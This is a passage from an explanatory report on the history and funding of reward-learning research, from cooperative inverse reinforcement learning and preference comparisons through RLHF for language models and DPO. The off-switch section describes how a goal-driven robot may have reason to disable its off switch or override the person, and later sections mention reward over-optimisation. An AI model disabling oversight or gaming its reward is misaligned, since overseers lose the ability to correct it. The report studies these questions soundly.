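### Paperclips and staples

An example with office supplies shows what ordinary IRL can lose by assuming that people demonstrate a task as if no robot were watching.

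The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot using ordinary IRL infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It acts as if $\theta$ were 0.25, the average of the remaining values, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51, or 45.9.

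If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02. A robot that understands the hint then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

The hint is worth giving over a range of preferences. Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth $92(1 - \theta)$. Starting with one paperclip and one staple leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The second start is better when $\theta$ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and the same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92 (about 0.554). In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each anywhere in that range, whereas an expert who ignores the robot does so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

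The example proves that expert demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach, but not that they usually reduce the total value by much. The range covers about 11% of the possible values of $\theta$. Teaching raises the total value, averaged over all possible values of $\theta$, from 69 to only about 69.3.

### Five hundred reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared experts and teachers in a simulation, where a robot moved around a grid and some areas gave more reward than others. For the first half of each game, a program standing in for the human steered the robot. The robot then started again from a random place and had to earn reward on its own. It inferred the reward function with the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had developed for taxi routes.

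As an expert, the program went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. As a teacher, it chose the path $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, which grows with the gap between the path's feature counts, $\phi(\tau)$, and the counts the robot would expect from someone with the teacher's preferences, $\phi_\theta$. $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clear. On a map with two good areas, the teacher visited both, and the robot estimated the rewards much more accurately.

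The team tested both styles with reward functions built from 3 features and from 10, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each of the four conditions. The teacher did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward that the robot lost by misunderstanding the preferences. All the differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001), though with 500 simulated games per condition, even a modest difference could reach that level.

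A second experiment varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected someone fairly good but fallible. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not tell them apart. No people took part in either experiment, so neither shows that real users teach this way.

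### Cooking with a partner

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, modeled the human as someone who usually picks the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, rather than as perfectly rational. This human knows that the robot is learning from her, and the robot knows that she knows. Suppose the robot believes she wants salad when she wants soup, and she waits instead of adding spinach. The robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup.

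In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. With a much more erratic human, the figures fell to 29% and 24%, so the method depends on the human acting reasonably sensibly. It also depends on both players reading a signal the same way. If a person presses a blue button to ask for a blue object, a robot that has settled on the opposite convention will fetch a red one.

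The Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Berkeley centre supported this work. The military offices therefore helped pay for what the researchers called value alignment, a term more often associated with the philanthropists.

These games were still very slow to solve. For every turn, the planner had to consider every combination of the robot's action and the human's action under each possible recipe. With three recipes and three actions for each player, there are $3^3 \times 3$, or 81, combinations, and with six recipes there are 2,187. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that avoids most of this work. The human knows the recipe, so the planner can calculate her best response directly and consider only the robot's three actions. Solving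 a game with three recipes took 0.11 seconds instead of 395, and the older method ran out of memory with four recipes.

### A robot that accepts its off switch

The same four Berkeley researchers asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't finish the job once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

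Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth (10 + 0) / 2, or 5. The main theorem shows more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

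The advantage disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. In the example, the robot does better by going ahead without asking if the person decides wrongly more than 37.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. Engineers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is unsure about everything is not much use.

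In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original analysis treated the human as an irrational player and relied on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. This criticism applies mainly to the calculations for fallible humans, because the theorem about rational humans holds whatever the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised a more practical worry, that the switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

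The acknowledgments for the off-switch paper list the Berkeley centre, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley Deep Drive and the National Science Foundation, but no military funder. DARPA had supported an earlier paper by the same four people that year.

### Forgetting about lava

Engineers often write a reward function with particular conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who tests a robot on dirt and grass. Her reward function favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thought of lava, so the function does not mention it, and the robot later drives straight through some.

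Their solution was to treat the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote down and $w^*$ the ones she really has in mind. The robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)]\right)$$

where $\xi$ is the path a robot would take in the test conditions if it followed $\tilde{w}$. In other words, Alice probably wrote something that worked well where she tested it. The number $\beta$ says how good she is at this.

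The test area had no lava, so a weight of −10, 0 or +10 on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't rely on the zero implied by Alice's function. It plans for the worst plausible case, −10, and drives around the lava. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot ran into it less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It could do this even without a lava detector, using only unfamiliar sensor readings.

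The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the answer was to ask the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea. The Air Force's research office, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute all supported the 2017 paper. Both kinds of funder therefore paid for work on almost exactly the problem Crusher's engineers had faced, which was how to set costs for terrain nobody had fully anticipated.

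### Which two drives to compare

Preference comparisons are slow to collect, so the choice of question matters. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used software to design pairs of short drives for people to compare. The software searched for the pair whose answer would rule out the most remaining reward functions.

If 128 sets of weights are still possible and 120 of them score the first drive higher, the likely answer eliminates only eight. If they split 64 to 64, either answer eliminates half, and seven questions that each halve the remaining sets are enough to find the right one. Real answers are less reliable, so the software treats weights that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of discarding them. In simulated driving, this approach reached the desired reward function faster than choosing questions without regard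 to what the software had yet to learn.

*Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), from Stanford's ILIAD laboratory, explains that finding the best question is computationally intractable, so the software uses a good approximation. ILIAD, which Dorsa Sadigh went on to lead, worked on several weaknesses of the method. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that each comparison gives very little information, and added demonstrations to speed up learning. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addressed the less obvious problem that the question that would teach the software most may be very hard for people to answer, such as a choice between two nearly identical drives. Its method therefore weighs the value of a correct answer against the chance of getting one. Bıyık, Huynh and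 colleagues used a more flexible statistical model for the reward function in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*.

The National Science Foundation probably helped fund the 2017 driving paper by Sadigh and colleagues. A catalogue entry for the paper includes the number 1545126. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018), a page in an online archive of research on computer-controlled machines, lists that number as a foundation award to Berkeley for work on semi-autonomous systems. Two of the paper's four authors helped lead that project. The entry does not rule out other sponsors.

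### A push as a correction

People who work beside a robot arm sometimes push it. Ordinary controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return to the original path once the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues treated the push as a sign that the robot had the wrong objective. If someone pushes down on an arm carrying a mug, they probably want the mug closer to the table for the rest of the movement.

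The software first estimates the path that the person had in mind, $\xi_H$, by bending the robot's planned path, $\xi_R$, in the direction of the push. It then adjusts the weights:

$$\hat{\theta}_{t+1} = \hat{\theta}_t + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

$\Phi$ adds up the features along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose one feature is height, which totals 50 along the planned path and 20 along the corrected one. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot immediately plans a lower route.

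This is very close to the rule in maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues had developed partly with DARPA money. Bajcsy and colleagues point out the similarity. Their method differs mainly in learning from a nudge during the task, so the robot can finish the current task properly instead of improving only on the next one.

In one study, people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm during three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to a table and avoiding a laptop. In all three, they spent less effort and less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections. The researchers had told participants what the robot should do, which made the results easier to compare but left out people who are unsure what they want. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues returned to the subject in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections,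 and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined pushes with demonstrations and preferences.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method from Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin intended to help robots outperform their teachers rather than only match them. T-REX starts with several poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function to pairs of these demonstrations with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons. If a simulated walking robot goes further in the better demonstrations, the learned function may give an even higher score to a run that goes further than all of them.

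The researchers tested T-REX on three simulated walking and running tasks. In two of them, it performed significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstrator skill, even though it saw only the resulting movements and not the demonstrator's actions. The rankings have to favor the right behavior, though. If the faster runs also leaned forward more, the software could learn to reward leaning.

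### Trust in a search team

More recent military-funded work has tested whether people benefit when a robot adopts their priorities. For *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat and Shi worked with a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory and another at the University of Michigan. They had 54 students play a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot adviser recommended that the soldier either go straight in or send an armoured robot first. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to arrive, but meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health by five points.

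Players differed in how they weighed health against time. One version of the adviser assumed that every player shared its priorities. A second learned the player's priorities but used them only to predict what the player would do. The third learned them and based its advice on them.

In the first experiment, with 30 players, the adviser started with a good estimate of a typical student's priorities, based on earlier data. From that starting point, adapting to each player brought no benefit, and players said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that never learned. The researchers suspected that small adjustments made the adaptive version seem unpredictable.

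In the second experiment, the other 24 players used an adviser that began with no such estimate. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the adaptive version and 0.42 for the one that never learned. Players followed the adaptive version's advice at about 36 sites and the other's at 28. Scores were also higher with the adaptive version, at 51.6 versus 45.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement, but an army would want to know whether the adaptive version improves performance before encouraging soldiers to rely on its advice.

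The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the study. Bhat and Shi compared their scenario to Squad X, a DARPA programme in which people receive recommendations from air and ground robots.

### Fifteen papers and their funders

The table lists funders as named in the acknowledgments but omits some grant numbers. ONR and AFOSR are the Navy's and Air Force's research offices, and a MURI is a Pentagon award for research across disciplines. "Unconfirmed" means the same as in the earlier table of rating and comparison papers.

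| Paper | Subject | Funders as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Cooperative IRL | DARPA Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX) program; Berkeley Deep Drive Center; Center for Human Compatible AI; Future of Life Institute; Defense Sciences Office; NSF Graduate Research Fellowship |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Off-switch game | Center for Human Compatible AI; Open Philanthropy Project; Berkeley Deep Drive Center; Future of Life Institute; NSF Career Award; NSF Graduate Research Fellowship |
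| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | Inverse reward design | Center for Human Compatible AI; Open Philanthropy Project; Future of Life Institute; AFOSR; NSF Graduate Research Fellowship |
| Fisac and colleagues, 2017 | Cooperative cooking | ONR, Embedded Humans MURI; AFOSR, Implicit Communication; Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017 | Physical corrections | Unconfirmed |
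| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Choosing comparisons | Unconfirmed, probably NSF |
| Malik and colleagues, 2018 | Faster cooperative IRL | Unconfirmed |
| *Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018 | Questions for designers | Unconfirmed |
| *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019 | T-REX | Unconfirmed |
| Palan and colleagues, 2019 | Demonstrations with comparisons | Unconfirmed |
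| *Asking Easy Questions*, 2019 | Questions people can answer | Unconfirmed |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020 | Flexible reward functions | Unconfirmed, possibly NSF |
| Losey and colleagues, 2021 | Physical corrections | Unconfirmed |
| *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2022 | Combining three kinds of feedback | Unconfirmed |
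| Bhat and Shi, 2023 | Trust in a search team | Air Force Office of Scientific Research |

Five of the 15 papers have confirmed funders. Three of these list both defence money and philanthropy, one lists philanthropy but no defence money, and one lists defence money but no philanthropy. The three include the cooking paper by Fisac and colleagues, which acknowledges the Berkeley centre but no foundation directly. It seems fair to count the centre as philanthropic because it got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. If it is not counted, two papers list both kinds and two list defence money but no philanthropy.

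These figures are a poor guide to robotics as a whole. The papers are a selection of work on closely related methods, not a random sample, and none is later than 2023. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan worked on all four Berkeley papers with confirmed funders, so the mix of military and philanthropic money may reflect one small circle of researchers. The figures also include no papers without military or philanthropic money, which is probably misleading. The National Science Foundation probably supported the driving paper and may have supported the one by Bıyık and colleagues, since its public repository holds a copy of that paper. If it was the only sponsor of either, that paper would belong in the "neither" group.

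## Who paid for the step from simulated robots to language models?

Two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, paid for most of this step by employing the researchers. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit that relied on donations, and Open Philanthropy had just pledged it $30 million. Military agencies helped pay for an algorithm that trained the simulated robots, and its successor later trained language models. There is much less evidence that these agencies paid for the idea of learning from comparisons.

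### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the simulated robot practised, people compared clips of it, and software refitted the reward function to their answers. The reward function therefore kept changing as the robot practised, so the team chose algorithms that cope well with such changes. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread, because comparisons show only the differences between the clips' total rewards.

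A few hundred answers fit many different reward functions, so the team trained an ensemble, usually of three neural networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the answers, in which some appeared twice and others not at all. The robot's reward was the average of the networks' rescaled predictions.

The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions differed most. If three networks put the chance that a person will prefer the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the person's answer will help to correct it. Predictions of 85%, 90% and 95% are close together, so the answer will probably change the networks little. The software would also pass over a pair for which all three networks predicted 50%, because their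 predictions agree, even though the person's preference is uncertain.

The team also had to remove clues about the goal from the simulations. In the usual versions of several tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so the software can learn something about the task without human help. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that the software had to learn about. They also removed the usual penalty for straining the joints, because a person watching a video can't see the strain.

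### A backflip in under an hour

The team tried eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared clips. With about 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function, though their training was less stable.

To see how much human error mattered, the team also trained robots on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these answers, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, probably because the learned function also gave credit for movements that usually lead to reward, which made the task easier to learn. In most tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. With a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the program because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which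 the robot stood upright.

These comparisons between people and the program are fairly weak evidence. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs, and one of the researchers answered in place of the contractors on two of the eight tasks.

The backflip better showed why the method was useful, because the task had no reward function. A researcher made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and a one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from another 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye, so they showed that the method could work but not how often it would.

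Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human answers per game, the software learned substantially in most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. It never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. A beginner rarely overtakes another car by luck, but people gave credit for getting closer to one.

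A test with *Pong* showed why the three processes had to overlap. When the team collected every answer at the start of training, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies.

The experiments were cheap to run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that asking even fewer questions would save little, since computing already cost almost as much as the human labor. At roughly $61 a run, almost any laboratory could have afforded to repeat the experiment. The researchers' time, which the estimate leaves out, was presumably the larger expense.

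### OpenAI's donors

The acknowledgments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" thank OpenAI and DeepMind for "a supportive research environment" and name no government agency or foundation. DeepMind's funding was corporate, since Google owned it, while donors funded OpenAI.

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) listed its donors as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The non-profit received far less than $1 billion: under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). OpenAI published these figures during a legal dispute with Musk, but he gave a similar figure for his own donations in court, $38 million (Legum,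 2026). Musk had also paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grants, which supported reward learning at universities, before he funded the laboratory that scaled it up.

Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017 that it had recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The $30 million total is less than a quarter of what OpenAI says its non-profit raised. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

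Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where he saw promising work. Open Philanthropy explained the unusual size of the grant by arguing that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risks.

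The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. On the 2017 paper, only Amodei and Christiano list OpenAI as their affiliation.

The dates make it doubtful that Open Philanthropy paid for the paper. It appeared in June 2017, three months after the grant announcement, and much of the work had probably begun before any of the money arrived. We can say only that Open Philanthropy became a major supporter of OpenAI while two of its own advisers were finishing the research there. The money was for general support, so there is no budget line to check.

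Later grants are harder to check for ties of this kind. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. A later grant page that mentions no relationships may therefore reflect the policy rather than an absence of ties.

Opinions differ on how much OpenAI needed the grant. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money sooner. Another replied that expensive research depends partly on luck, so $30 million bought more chances of a breakthrough.

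OpenAI was short of cash soon afterwards. Musk withheld funding in late 2017 during a dispute over control, and OpenAI says Hoffman covered salaries and operations. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, a live blog of the 2026 trial, reports that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target. The blog lists Good Ventures, which funds Open Philanthropy's grants, among that year's major donors. If Good Ventures paid its $10 million for 2018 on schedule, it supplied about a fifth of the total.

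### From clips to sentences

Some of the same researchers soon proposed using learned rewards far beyond robots and games. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued that reinforcement learning could in principle cover nearly any valuable task done on a computer, if software could learn what the user wanted. Their plan relied on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge alone, they suggested using systems already trained this way to help. DeepMind employed everyone on the team except one member, who was an intern there.

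Most people can recognise a good summary more quickly than they can write one, so language suits this assumption well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. People read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to score well on the reward model.

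The simulated robots had started out moving at random, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, which careless training might ruin. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text that follows, and $r$ is the learned reward. $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that text, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a sentence has a learned reward of 3, but the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write it. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5, which halves the reward. A strange string of words that wrongly gets a high learned reward would usually be very unlikely under the original model, so the penalty for learning to write it would be large.

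About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the writing, for example to make it more cheerful. Summaries took 60,000, and even then the models mostly copied sentences from the article. Copying helps avoid factual errors, and people checking summaries quickly seem to have tended to reward it.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked on that problem with larger models, closer contact with the people giving the judgments, and comparisons collected in large batches instead of continuously. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. They also found that training too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, much as the *Pong* player had gone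 wrong by maximising an incomplete reward.

Both of these papers dealt with a few narrow tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved on to the open-ended requests that OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses for the model to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each request, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then fitted a reward function to these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the model against it. People preferred the responses of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same procedure.

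OpenAI employed the researchers and paid for all three steps, but its own sources of money changed. Open Philanthropy's three years of support came when the research was least certain to work, and overlapped with the first language paper and perhaps with early work on the second. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By 2022 OpenAI depended mainly on investors.

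### Ideas, people and tools

Earlier robotics funders could still have contributed indirectly, through ideas that the 2017 team borrowed. Christiano and colleagues say their method can be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which DARPA had helped fund, but they don't say that the idea came from there. They also cite TAMER, another project with DARPA money, but call its algorithm less similar to theirs. The Pentagon therefore contributed little through ideas, unless it turns out to have paid for the 2012 Oregon paper.

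People are another possible link. John Schulman, formerly Pieter Abbeel's doctoral student at Berkeley, was a founding member of OpenAI and helped write the 2022 paper on following instructions. Abbeel and Sergey Levine were advisers to OpenAI when it launched. All three had worked on military-funded research, as the next example shows. Military-funded robotics laboratories supplied OpenAI with experts in reinforcement learning, but Christiano, who was most responsible for the work on comparisons, had trained in theoretical computer science. He led the 2017 paper and worked on all three language papers.

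The strongest link is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used to train all their simulated robots. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* to try to stop reinforcement learning from making large changes based on little evidence. Suppose the table-cleaning arm wipes left and right equally often, and wiping left happens to go well a few times. An algorithm that relied on this small sample might make the arm wipe left every time and do the job worse.

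TRPO looks for the policy that would have done best on recent experience, but only among policies close to the current one:

$$\max_\theta \; E\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \leq \delta$$

The fraction shows how much more likely the new policy is to take action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is the total reward expected after that action under the old policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\delta$ is the limit on that difference. If every situation were like the choice between left and right, a limit of 0.01 would let one update raise the chance of wiping left from 50% to about 57%. The arm could still end up always wiping left, but only if the evidence continued to support that choice over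 many updates.

Schulman and colleagues first proved that a related method, which uses a penalty instead of a limit, never makes the policy worse. When a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, the penalty formula multiplies the largest possible advantage of any action by 39,600. A penalty that large makes the steps so small that training would take far too long, so the practical version gives up the guarantee to learn faster. It still improved fairly steadily in tests on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games.

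The acknowledgments of the TRPO paper name the Office of Naval Research, a DARPA Young Faculty Award and the Army Research Office, through MAST, a programme on small autonomous robots. In 2017, Schulman and others at OpenAI developed a simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically stops rewarding a change once an action has become about 20% more or less likely. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts the two algorithms in the same family. All three OpenAI language papers used PPO. Defence money therefore helped pay for TRPO, the direct ancestor of the algorithm that trained the first RLHF language models.

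RLHF might still have been possible without TRPO. Christiano and colleagues used a different algorithm for the Atari games and said any suitable one would do. TRPO probably saved them time on the robots, and PPO might have looked different or arrived later without it.

The simulated robots ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator from Emanuel Todorov's laboratory at the University of Washington, which built it because existing simulators were too slow for planning movements in real time. In *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, Tassa, Erez and Todorov estimated that planning half a second ahead for a robot with 20 joints meant simulating 4,000 steps in about a hundredth of a second. That speed also helps with trial-and-error learning, since a robot may need millions of simulated steps to learn to walk.

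DARPA paid for at least some of the laboratory's work with MuJoCo. Erez, Lowrey and colleagues used MuJoCo to plan movements for DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid. Their paper, *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots*, credits DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Three people spent about three weeks writing and tuning the cost functions for walking, standing up and getting into a car, the kind of work that learning from comparisons was meant to avoid. Todorov's slides, *Synthesis of complex movements with optimal control*, also name the National Institutes of Health as a funder.

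The laboratory introduced MuJoCo in a separate 2012 paper, before the contest, and that paper's funders are unconfirmed. DARPA may have paid to build the simulator, or only to use and improve it. Its later owners were private companies. Roboti developed it until DeepMind bought it in October 2021 and made it free, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*.

### Back to robots

Methods developed for language models have since returned to robotics. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the most influential of them in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which does without both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They started from the drift penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had used. With that penalty, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the model's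 own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Engineers can then fit the language model directly to people's choices. Suppose training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other. With $\beta$ at 1, the model in effect predicts that a person will prefer the first response with odds of four to one, or 80%. If people choose the second response more than 20% of the time, training shifts the probabilities back.

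A chatbot's response can count as one choice, but a robot makes hundreds of small movements, which may not have the expected effect. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) adapted the approach to this problem in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They assumed that people judge a clip by how close each action comes to the best available, rather than by the reward collected. A person might therefore prefer a clip of an arm reaching steadily for a cup to a clip of an arm that starts next to the cup and hesitates. Under this assumption, software can compare two clips by adding up how likely the policy was to choose each action in them, again without a reward function. The experiments used simulated robot arms. The team included Brad Knox, who had developed TAMER, Scott Niekum, whose group had worked on T-REX, and Dorsa Sadigh, whose group had worked on choosing comparisons.

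Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and produce movements. In late 2024, American university researchers introduced GRAPE, which trains such a model with a version of DPO that compares whole attempts at a task. Much of the judging came from software, including a vision-language model that proposed what each stage of the task should achieve, so the preferences were only partly human.

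Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, reported in November 2025 that it had improved a vision-language-action model with practice, success-or-failure labels, and corrections from people who took over when the robot made mistakes. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Their training relied on corrections and outcomes rather than comparisons, so it was closer to the older work on demonstrations than to the 2017 paper.

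Investors, including OpenAI, paid for Physical Intelligence's work. Levine, who co-founded the company, had earlier received money from Open Philanthropy for research on robots with the wrong objective. *Direct Preference Optimization*, *Contrastive Preference Learning* and GRAPE came largely from American universities, and their funders are unconfirmed.

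## Did funders' priorities change the research questions?

Funders' priorities changed the settings in which researchers studied human preferences, and sometimes the methods they tried, but there is less evidence of changes to the underlying questions. In the best-documented cases, researchers were already working on reward learning, or something close to it, before they received the funding. Evidence from biomedicine suggests that moving an established scientist to a new topic is expensive. Funding probably has more effect on who enters a field and whose work grows.

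### Steering, selection and relabelling

A funder that wants robots to understand people's wishes might pay a laboratory, which then publishes a paper on a table-cleaning arm that learns from comparisons. The paper's topic matches the funder's aim, but the match could have several explanations.

The funder may have steered the laboratory away from a question it would otherwise have studied, such as how a robot arm grips a sponge. If so, the laboratory's topic should change after the call for proposals or the award, and topics at similar laboratories without the money should change less. The laboratory might also drop the new topic once the money ran out.

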